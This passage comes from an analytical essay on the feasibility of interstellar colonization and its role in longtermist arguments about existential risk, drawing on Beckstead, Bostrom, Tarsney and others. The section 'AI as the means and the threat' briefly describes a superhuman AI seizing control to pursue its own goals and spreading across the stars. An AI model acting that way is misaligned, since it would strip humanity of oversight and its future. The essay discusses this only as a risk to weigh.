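Later estimates of how many people to send differ by a factor of several hundred, mostly because the researchers set different requirements. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended between 14,000 and 44,000 people, enough to survive a severe disaster on the way and still arrive with a varied population. In 2018 Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a 6,300-year voyage and found that 98 people could be enough if strict rules governed who had children with whom. Smith's range is safer to plan with, but it would require a very heavy ship.

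Beckstead's cheaper option was to send a few people with a store of embryos, sperm or eggs. Wakayama's group has tested part of this idea. In 2021 it reported healthy pups from freeze-dried mouse sperm that had spent nearly six years on the space station, and estimated from X-ray tests that such sperm could last about 200 years there. That is long enough for a trip at 0.1c or 0.05c, but too short for one at 0.01c without better shielding. The sperm would last less time in interstellar space, because the station orbits inside Earth's magnetic field.

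None of these obstacles looks fatal, but each of the solutions makes the ship heavier, which is one more reason to send machines.

### Voyager 1

Landis doubted that anyone could build a machine that would run for centuries. Beckstead's counterexample was Voyager 1, which NASA launched in September 1977. By 2014 it had gone more than 36 years without a critical mechanical failure, and it was expected to work until 2025, when its generators could no longer power any instrument.

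It has outlived that forecast partly because NASA has conserved its electricity, which comes from the heat of decaying plutonium. NASA has been switching off the two Voyagers' instruments one by one since the late 1980s to save power, Scientific American reported. The most recent instrument switched off on Voyager 1 was a particle detector, which engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) shut down on April 17, 2026, according to JPL's *NASA Shuts Off Instrument on Voyager 1 to Keep Spacecraft Operating* (2026).

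On November 14 the mission team learned that Voyager 1 had stopped sending science and engineering data, according to NASA's *Voyager 1 Engineers Analyze Data Issue, Ready to Confirm Light-day* (2026). Days later the spacecraft reached one light-day from Earth, about 25.9 billion km. Foust's *Light-day journey* (2026) reports that it was still broadcasting a strong carrier signal with nothing encoded in it, and that the project manager, Suzanne Dodd, was confident the data would return. Engineers had fixed a similar fault that began in November 2023, but Tangermann's *Voyager 1 Communication Fails Right as It Hits a Full Light-Day* (2026) reports that normal science did not resume until June 2024. On November 27 NASA said nothing had changed. It still expects the probe to keep working until at least 2027, according to Howell's *What's next for NASA interstellar Voyager 1 probe after passing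 1 light-day* (2026).

Voyager 1 has run for 49 years, and a trip to Proxima at 0.1c takes 42, so ordinary 1970s engineering already lasts about long enough for the fastest missions. At 0.01c the trip takes 420 years, so the machine would need to last nearly nine times as long as Voyager has. On a 4,200-year solar sail trip, it would need to last about 85 times as long. Plutonium-238 loses half its heat every 88 years, so less than 4% is left after 420 years, and a slower ship would need another source of power.

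One survivor is also weak statistical evidence. If a spacecraft has the same chance of failing every year, a design with an average life of only 16 years would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of reaching 49, so Voyager's record can't rule out a mediocre design that lasted by chance. Voyager is also a biased sample, because it is famous for having lasted.

More importantly, Voyager has had people looking after it. Dodd noted that a command takes a day to arrive and the reply takes another, so diagnosing anything takes at least two days. At Proxima the same exchange would take eight and a half years. An interstellar machine would therefore have to find and repair its own faults, which Landis said nobody had demonstrated. Armstrong and Sandberg avoid part of the problem by keeping the cargo inert for the journey, since equipment that isn't running doesn't wear out in the usual ways,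 but it still has to start up and work on arrival.

### A billion people

Stross's objection about scale is the best one Beckstead found. His figures, a billion people for an industrial civilization and hundreds of thousands for a colony, are guesses, but he is right that advanced industry needs a great many people. A top-end machine for printing patterns on computer chips has about 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own.

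Beckstead answered that sufficiently capable machines could do the building, though he described this as an intuition. He reported that the materials he read rarely discussed advanced AI and robotics, and that Sandberg was the only interviewee who emphasized them.

There are more reasons to accept the intuition than he gave. Many of Stross's billion people teach or entertain others, or support those who don't work, and a robot colony could do without most of them. The knowledge it needed would also weigh very little. Armstrong and Sandberg cite an estimate of 2.4 × 10²¹ bits for all the data in the human world, which would weigh under three grams if stored at the density of DNA. Machines can also operate in places where humans can't live. Stross estimated that less than 0.1% of all the places and times in Earth's history would have suited humans, whereas a robot that runs on sunlight and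 rock can use an asteroid. The colony would still have to turn rock into every part that its machines are made of.

In 1981, Robert Freitas and William Zachary tried to design a system that does this work. Their plan, which grew out of a NASA study the year before, was to land a seed factory of about 100 tonnes on the Moon. Its robots would mine the soil, separate the elements, and make and assemble parts, producing a second factory in about a year. Twenty doublings would turn one factory into about a million. Freitas's interstellar replicator, the 500-tonne design that Armstrong and Sandberg used as their upper bound, would take 500 years to copy itself, largely because it would have to collect fusion fuel.

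Nobody has built either. The closest anyone has come is RepRap, a 3D printer that Adrian Bowyer's group at the University of Bath used in 2008 to print the plastic parts for another RepRap. People still had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer. Alex Ellery, an engineer at Carleton University in Canada, has worked on making electric motors and electronics from lunar materials, and argued in 2022 that self-replicating probes were imminent. Because microchips are so hard to make, he sensibly proposes using vacuum tubes instead. But vacuum tubes are not a realistic way to run the advanced AI that Beckstead's machines need.

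The colony could at first use chips it brought with it. At one kilogram per robot, a tonne of chips would equip a thousand robots, or about ten doublings from a single one. After that, the colony has to make its own chips or stop growing, so a settlement that can survive without help from Earth eventually needs to make them.

By late 2026, Stross's doubt about whether advanced AI is possible at all is mostly outdated for mental work. AI systems write and repair large programs, prove hard theorems and do scientific research, often for long periods without human direction. A colony would need a lot of this work, such as designing equipment and working out why it broke.

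But a robot that breaks its drill on the wrong rock can't simply try again, as a program can within seconds of a failed repair. No AI system runs a mine, a refinery, a chip plant and a repair shop as one chain without people, and success at software is only indirect evidence that one could. Today's AI also depends on the industry that a colony would have to reproduce, since its chips come from some of the most complicated factories on Earth. The remaining uncertainty in Beckstead's intuition is now mostly about physical manipulation and materials. The intuition is a reasonable bet, since he allowed unlimited time and living things already build copies of themselves out of common elements. It would be a much better bet if somebody had built a factory that could copy even 95% of itself by weight without human help.

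### The empty sky

If colonization is possible for us, it should have been possible for others. In 1975, the astronomer Michael Hart calculated that settlers moving at 0.1c could cross most of the galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if they paused between voyages (quoted in Haqq-Misra and Fauchez, 2022, *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox*). The galaxy is thousands of times older than that, yet no alien settlers seem to be here. One explanation, which Landis raised with Beckstead, is that some unknown obstacle stops everyone.

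Armstrong and Sandberg made the puzzle harder by including other galaxies. With the equations they had used to calculate how far human probes could travel, they counted the galaxies from which a civilization could have reached us by now. At 0.5c, the count is 263,000 galaxies if the travelers left a billion years ago and 2.57 million if they left two billion years ago. At 0.99c, with a departure five billion years ago, it is 388 million. Armstrong and Sandberg acknowledge that a limit on automation, speed or how long machines can function would explain the silence, but Beckstead's conclusion depends on automated, fast and long-lasting machines. Such a limit would also have to apply to every species, whatever technology it invented.

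Another possible explanation for why we see no alien civilizations is that they destroy themselves before launching interstellar probes, but they would have to do so very reliably. Armstrong and Sandberg think the gap between acquiring dangerous technology and launching the probes could be as short as a few decades, and a civilization spread around its own solar system would be harder to destroy.

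In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) argue that exponential expansion uses up resources, so civilizations either slow down or collapse. They note that some human societies have never grown exponentially, and that a slower-growing humanity could still colonize space. If they are right, starflight is feasible and the weak point is Beckstead's assumption of "business as usual".

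Slow travel alone does little to explain the Fermi paradox, however. In *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2020), Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues modeled settlers whose ships travel at only 30 km per second, less than twice Voyager 1's speed. In their model, the galaxy still fills up within about a billion years because stars move and carry settlements with them.

The same model allows for gaps in settlement. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues assumed that only some star systems are suitable and that settlements eventually die. With ships that reach 10 light years at 0.01c, 3% of systems suitable and settlements lasting a million years, they found roughly a 10% chance that a system like ours would go unvisited for at least the last million years while the galaxy still had settlers. In another run, small clusters of stars kept resettling one another while large regions stayed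 empty, and the chance was about 89%. Older visits could have left no surviving trace, since a 10,000-year settlement four billion years ago would almost certainly have vanished from the geological record.

This works much better for human settlers than for Beckstead's machines, because the gaps depend largely on good planets being rare. Nearly every system would suit a machine that can get what it needs from any asteroid, so the gaps would mostly close unless settlements were short-lived.

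Haqq-Misra and Fauchez suggest instead that settlers prefer small, long-lived stars. Orange dwarfs, somewhat smaller than the Sun, make up 13% of stars and last 17 to 70 billion years, compared with about 10 billion for the Sun. By waiting for stars to drift close, a civilization could settle every orange dwarf within two billion years in trips of no more than about two light years. The idea is ingenious, but it fails if even one group comes to prefer other stars during those billions of years.

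The simplest explanation is that there is nobody else. Armstrong and Sandberg thought their count weakened it, because intelligent life would have to be rarer by many orders of magnitude. Five years later Sandberg, with Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, made a strong case for it in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018). People usually estimate the number of civilizations by multiplying one best guess for each step, such as the fraction of planets where life begins. With 100 billion stars and nine steps, each with a probability of 0.1, the answer is 100 civilizations, and an empty galaxy looks almost impossible. But if each probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average is still 100, and the chance of an empty galaxy is about one in five, because a few low values can make the total tiny.

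The real uncertainty is far wider, especially about how often life begins. Using ranges meant to reflect current knowledge, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord put the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 53% to 99.6%, and in the observable universe at 39% to 85%, depending on how strongly one counts the failure to detect anyone as evidence. This uncertainty spans dozens of orders of magnitude, while including another 2.57 million galaxies increases the number of galaxies by only about six, so the extra galaxies strengthen the paradox much less than they first appear to.

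How much the silence should worry Beckstead depends on how likely it would be if colonization were feasible. Suppose someone starts out 10% confident that nobody can ever colonize other stars. If the chance of silence were 40% even with colonization feasible, which is near the bottom of the range for the observable universe, observing silence would raise that confidence to about 22%. If the chance were only 5%, it would raise it to 69%. The work on uncertainty supports something like the first case, so the silence is a moderate reason to doubt that colonization is feasible.

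Beckstead's conclusion might hold even if some obstacle explains why nobody has filled the galaxy, because it requires a self-sufficient settlement around only one other star. In the model by Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, when suitable systems are scarce, the lack of visitors is consistent with a galaxy where each settlement founds, on average, only one more before it dies.

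## What the conclusion does in arguments about existential risk

A settlement around one other star would be enough to prove Beckstead right, but the moral arguments that led him to the question depend on settling far more stars. In "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper that Beckstead quoted in his review for the Global Priorities Project, Nick Bostrom estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star supported 10¹⁰ biological people, somewhat more than are alive now, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time.

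Bostrom got a much larger number by counting simulated minds instead of people. He assumed that a planet-sized computer running on a star's energy could do 10⁴² operations a second, and that a human brain does about 10¹⁷. That gives 10²⁵ minds per star and 10³⁸ in the supercluster. If each mind lives for a hundred years, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10³⁸ fewer lives. *Superintelligence 8*, part of a reading guide to Bostrom's later book, gives 10⁵⁸ simulated lives for everything people might ultimately reach.

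Bostrom concluded that safety matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now could speed up or delay settlement by decades at most. If the future lasts a billion years, cutting the risk of losing it by one percentage point is worth ten million years of delay. The number of stars doesn't affect this comparison, because it multiplies the losses from delay and extinction equally. It does matter when the choice is between preventing extinction and helping people who are alive now, because more stars increase only the value of preventing extinction.

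### A larger future and a longer one

Beckstead (2013), in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, argued that settling space could make humanity's future longer as well as larger. Some stars will burn for up to 100 trillion years, and once people live around many of them, it would take a cosmic catastrophe or several independent disasters to kill everybody. He gave our descendants at least a 1% chance of lasting a billion years and, if they did, at least a 1% chance of settling space and lasting the full 100 trillion. Multiplying 100 trillion years by both probabilities gives an expected 10 billion years. He chose both percentages as cautious betting odds and thought lower ones would be overconfident.

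Having several settlements greatly reduces the risk of extinction if the dangers they face are independent. If each settlement has a 1% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that five independent ones all die out in the same century is one in ten billion. But some dangers could reach every settlement. If these account for a tenth of that 1%, civilization lasts only about 100,000 years on average, however many stars it settles. An average of 100 trillion years would require a shared risk of about one in a trillion per century.

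### Without the stars

Beckstead remarks that these arguments do not "essentially depend" on settling space, and a simple calculation can test this. If ten billion people live on Earth at any time for the next billion years, each for a hundred years, there will be 10¹⁷ lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 10¹¹ lives in expectation, more than ten times the number of people alive today.

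The result depends heavily on the assumption that humanity lasts a billion years. With a constant 1% risk of extinction per century, humanity lasts about 100 more centuries on average. The future then contains only 10¹² lives, and the same cut in this century's risk is worth a million lives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the cost of saving a life with antimalarial bednets at about $4,000. Saving a million lives with bednets would therefore cost about $4 billion, so reducing the risk saves more lives per dollar only if it costs less than that.

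| Future | Expected lives | Gain from cutting extinction risk by one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, constant 1% risk per century | 10¹² | 10⁶ |
| Earth for a billion years | 10¹⁷ | 10¹¹ |
| One-in-a-million chance of 10¹³ stars for a billion years | 10²⁴ | 10¹⁸ |

In the last row, even a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the stars multiplies the expected population at any one time by ten million. This estimate is optimistic, because ships traveling at 0.1c would need about 550 million years to reach the edge of the supercluster. A civilization whose settlements all shared a 1% risk of extinction per century would last 10,000 years on average, long enough to spread about 1,000 light years. It would therefore have to reduce that risk before it could become very large.

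Beckstead's thesis provides a harder test of his remark. It compares a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk with making the present century go twice as well for the whole world. With 10 billion expected years ahead, the reduction is worth 10,000 years of civilization, or 100 times the benefit of doubling the century's value. If we remove space settlement but keep his 1% chance that civilization lasts a billion years, the reduction is worth only 10 years, a tenth of that benefit.

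On Beckstead's own cautious figures, the result of that comparison depends on whether humanity can colonize other stars. However, doubling the value of a century for everyone on Earth would be an enormous achievement, and a one-in-a-million cut in risk might take far fewer resources. Beckstead's remark holds up if he meant that extinction deserves much more attention than it gets, but it is harder to defend if he meant that reducing the risk matters far more than nearly everything else.

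### Who needs the review

Someone who simply maximizes expected value needs Beckstead's review to establish only a tiny chance of colonization. On Bostrom's numbers, the expected population around other stars exceeds Earth's unless the chance of settling them is below about one in 10¹³. Raising that chance from 10% to 80% makes the expected population eight times larger, which is small compared with a factor of 10¹³. The correspondents who told Beckstead there was no reasonable chance of colonization would have needed to be almost certain that it was impossible for their objection to change this person's conclusion.

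The review matters more to people who discount very small probabilities. They might ignore a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the stars, but not an even chance. But they also have to consider the chance that a particular action prevents extinction. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Christian Tarsney estimated very cautiously that a $1 million grant would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in 100 trillion. Someone who ignores chances that small has no reason to make the grant, even if settlement is certain. If a whole society could cut the risk by a percentage point, that change would be too large to ignore on the same grounds.

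Beckstead spent two chapters of his thesis on how to weigh small chances of enormous payoffs, and did not solve the problem. The simplest principles that support his case also imply that any chance of an infinitely good outcome, however small, is better than any chance of a finitely good one. Rejecting that implication conflicts with other principles that seem obvious. He advised continuing to use the inconsistent principles "tastefully". He was open about the inconsistency, but his advice gives little guidance on whether to fund a project that is unlikely to succeed.

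The review makes no difference to people who hold a strict person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody. On this view, people who are never born lose nothing, so it is no loss if other stars are never settled. Extinction would still be terrible because of what it would do to people who are already alive. Beckstead rejected the view, but on ethical grounds that don't depend on whether space colonization is feasible.

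### How later writers use settlement

Tarsney put the size of the future and its safety into one model. He compared two uses of $1 million: public health programs that add 10,000 years of healthy life, and research to reduce the risk of extinction. The value of the second grant is roughly:

value = p × ∫ (E + S × n(st)) × e^(−rt) dt

Here p is the increase in the chance that civilization survives the next thousand years, and t is the time after that. E is the yearly value of civilization on Earth, S is the yearly value of a settled star, and n(st) is the number of stars settlers can reach by traveling at speed s for time t. The last factor is the chance that no event has yet canceled the grant's effect. Such events happen at a yearly rate r and include a later extinction and the arrival of another intelligent species that would have replaced us anyway.

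Tarsney assumed that each star supports 300 million people and that settlement spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. The table gives the value of the risk grant as a multiple of the value of the health grant.

| Canceling events per year (r) | With settlement | Earth only |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 0.01 |

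With settlement, the risk grant is better if r is below about 0.000135 a year, or a little over 1% per century. Without settlement, r must be below 0.000000012 a year, which is a very demanding standard for a civilization on one planet. At 1% per century, the risk grant is therefore better only with settlement.

At a tenth of the speed, settlers reach a thousandth as many stars in a given time, but the break-even rate in Tarsney's formula falls less than sixfold, to about 0.000024 a year. Doubts about whether engines can reach 0.1c therefore weaken the moral argument only somewhat, provided that slower ships can still found settlements.

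Tarsney made p deliberately low. If the grant cut the risk by one in ten billion and the solar system someday held a hundred times as much value as Earth does now, the risk grant would be worth more than the health grant even without starflight, at any r below about 0.006 a year. He also showed that a one-in-a-thousand chance of settlement, combined with a one-in-a-thousand chance that r is one in a million or less, makes the risk grant worth at least 47 times as much as the health grant. But nearly all of that value then comes from a one-in-a-million scenario, and he thought it was reasonable to worry about relying on something so unlikely.

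Greaves and MacAskill used population scenarios instead. For biological people, they gave 10¹⁴ future lives if humanity stays on Earth and lasts as long as a typical mammal species, 10²⁷ if it spreads through the solar system, and 10³⁶ if it settles the Milky Way. Allowing for digital minds raises the totals to 10¹⁸, 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁵. Spreading from Earth to the solar system therefore multiplies the total by 10¹³ for biological people and 10¹² with digital minds, and settling the galaxy multiplies it by a further 10⁹ and 10¹⁵ respectively. Because the first step is so large in both cases, a good part of the astronomical argument would survive if starflight proved impossible, though it would still require vast habitats in space.

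They cited Beckstead's review and Armstrong and Sandberg's paper as evidence that space settlement is feasible, and wrote that there are "no known obstacles" to it. That overstates the review, which lists many obstacles and proposed solutions. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cited the review for the more careful claim that there is probably no barrier in principle. Muehlhauser included it in a list of strategic questions about AI, under the question of how much of the universe people could use with advanced AI. According to a later discussion of the review's value, Bostrom's figure of 10¹³ stars drops to one if people can't leave the solar system.

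### AI as the means and the threat

Beckstead expected AI to make settlement possible, but the same technology might prevent people from benefiting from it. Greaves and MacAskill describe two ways this could happen. An AI much more capable than humans might take control in pursuit of its own goals, or an authoritarian ruler might use such a system to make a regime permanent. Either the AI or the regime might still settle other stars, because more resources are useful for almost any goal, and the machines that make Beckstead optimistic about settlement could spread bad values as efficiently as good ones.

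Space settlement offers little protection against hostile AI. Gottlieb argues that separate settlements guard against disasters that strike one place, but he follows the philosopher Toby Ord in treating AI as a likely exception, since a hostile system that overwhelmed Earth could probably reach the colonies too. Also, if settling the stars requires advanced AI, people have to survive its arrival before any distant settlements can protect them.

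The possibility of settling other stars raises the stakes of every extinction risk by the same factor, so it cannot show that AI deserves more money than pandemics or asteroids. Making AI risk a priority also requires showing that the risk is substantial and that people can reduce it. Greaves and MacAskill assumed at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe in the next century, well below the median of 5% in a 2018 survey of AI researchers, and assumed that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They acknowledged that no hard quantitative evidence supports cost-effectiveness estimates for AI safety.

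On those assumptions, spending on AI safety does more good than spending on bednets even if humanity never leaves Earth. With 10¹⁴ future lives, each $100 spent on AI safety does as much good as saving 100 lives, compared with 0.025 lives for bednets. AI safety would still beat bednets if its benefit per dollar were a thousand times smaller than assumed. Without space settlement or digital minds, the same $100 saves 0.02 lives if spent on preventing pandemics and 0.00003 if spent on finding more asteroids, so both do less good than bednets. The case for working on AI risk therefore depends much more on whether the work helps than on whether humans can reach other stars.

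### Objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer afterward. His objection matters because, if the risk of extinction is the same in every century, eliminating this century's risk entirely is worth exactly one extra century, whatever the level of risk. A higher risk leaves more to eliminate, but it also shortens the future that follows by the same proportion. Tarsney adds that settlement clearly protects against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are arguably minor threats compared with AI and engineered diseases. People could hardly have imagined most of today's worst dangers a century ago, so new ones may keep appearing.

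The best reply is that nobody knows how high the long-run risk will be. Suppose there is a 99% chance that it stays at 1% per century and a 1% chance that it falls to one in a million. The expected future is then about 10,000 centuries instead of 100, and almost all of it comes from the safer possibility, whose 1% chance is not absurdly small. This reply keeps much of the argument intact, but it needs some reason to think lasting safety is achievable, and being able to build starships is only weak evidence of that.

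Other critics think settlement itself would be a disaster. The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that it would bring new kinds of war, help tyrants, weaken restraints on dangerous technology and let people redirect asteroids at Earth. The philosopher Phil Torres expects it to produce suffering on an astronomical scale. Gottlieb replies that these dangers must be weighed against those of staying on Earth. He argues that better access to space would also help people deflect asteroids away from Earth. He also expects the nanotechnology and cybernetic modification that might make people alien to one another to come whether or not anyone settles space. He favors settlement, but with little confidence.

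The worry about conflict is harder to dismiss for other stars than for Mars. Gottlieb cites an estimate, based on historical empires, that governments work only where messages arrive within about three months, but a message to Proxima Centauri takes more than four years. The distance that keeps a disaster from spreading also prevents any common government from stopping a war or a cruel regime. Anyone who expects the future to contain more suffering than happiness, or who gives suffering much more weight, should consider it bad news that settlement is feasible, because settlement would multiply suffering as well as happiness.

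Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, saw no obvious flaw in Bostrom's reasoning but did not let it dominate his decisions, because it relied on specific predictions about the distant future that had little support beyond speculation. Beckstead's review partly addresses this objection by giving reasons to believe one of those predictions, that humanity can colonize other stars. It has no bearing on how many people would live around each star, whether their lives would be good, or whether anything done today would still affect them.

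Karnofsky also doubted that accepting the argument would change much in practice, since helping people now may be a good way to help future generations. Beckstead partly agreed, writing in his thesis that ordinary help can make people more productive and speed up development, which might reduce some natural risks. He left open whether broad or narrowly targeted efforts do more for the far future. So someone who accepts every number in Bostrom's paper could still reasonably fund education or better government instead of work on a particular extinction risk.

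MacAskill (2025) raises a different objection in *Better Futures*, published by the research group Forethought. He accepts that the stakes are high but questions the focus on survival. In his illustration, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, but the future it then gets is only 10% as good as it could be. Guaranteeing survival would add 2% of the best possible future's value (20 percentage points multiplied by 10%). Making the future as good as possible whenever humanity survives would add 72%, or 36 times as much. MacAskill still ranks the two kinds of work only "in the same ballpark", because it is much less clear how to improve the quality of the distant future.

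Beckstead had made a similar point in 2013, when he argued against treating reducing existential risk as the only goal. He reasoned that a lasting change in values that made the whole future 1% better would be worth as much as cutting the risk of extinction by about one percentage point. If machines can settle the stars, the values of whoever sends them could spread across many systems and be very hard to change later. MacAskill therefore includes rules for space among the things worth working on now, along with the rights of digital minds and safeguards against a small group using AI to seize power.
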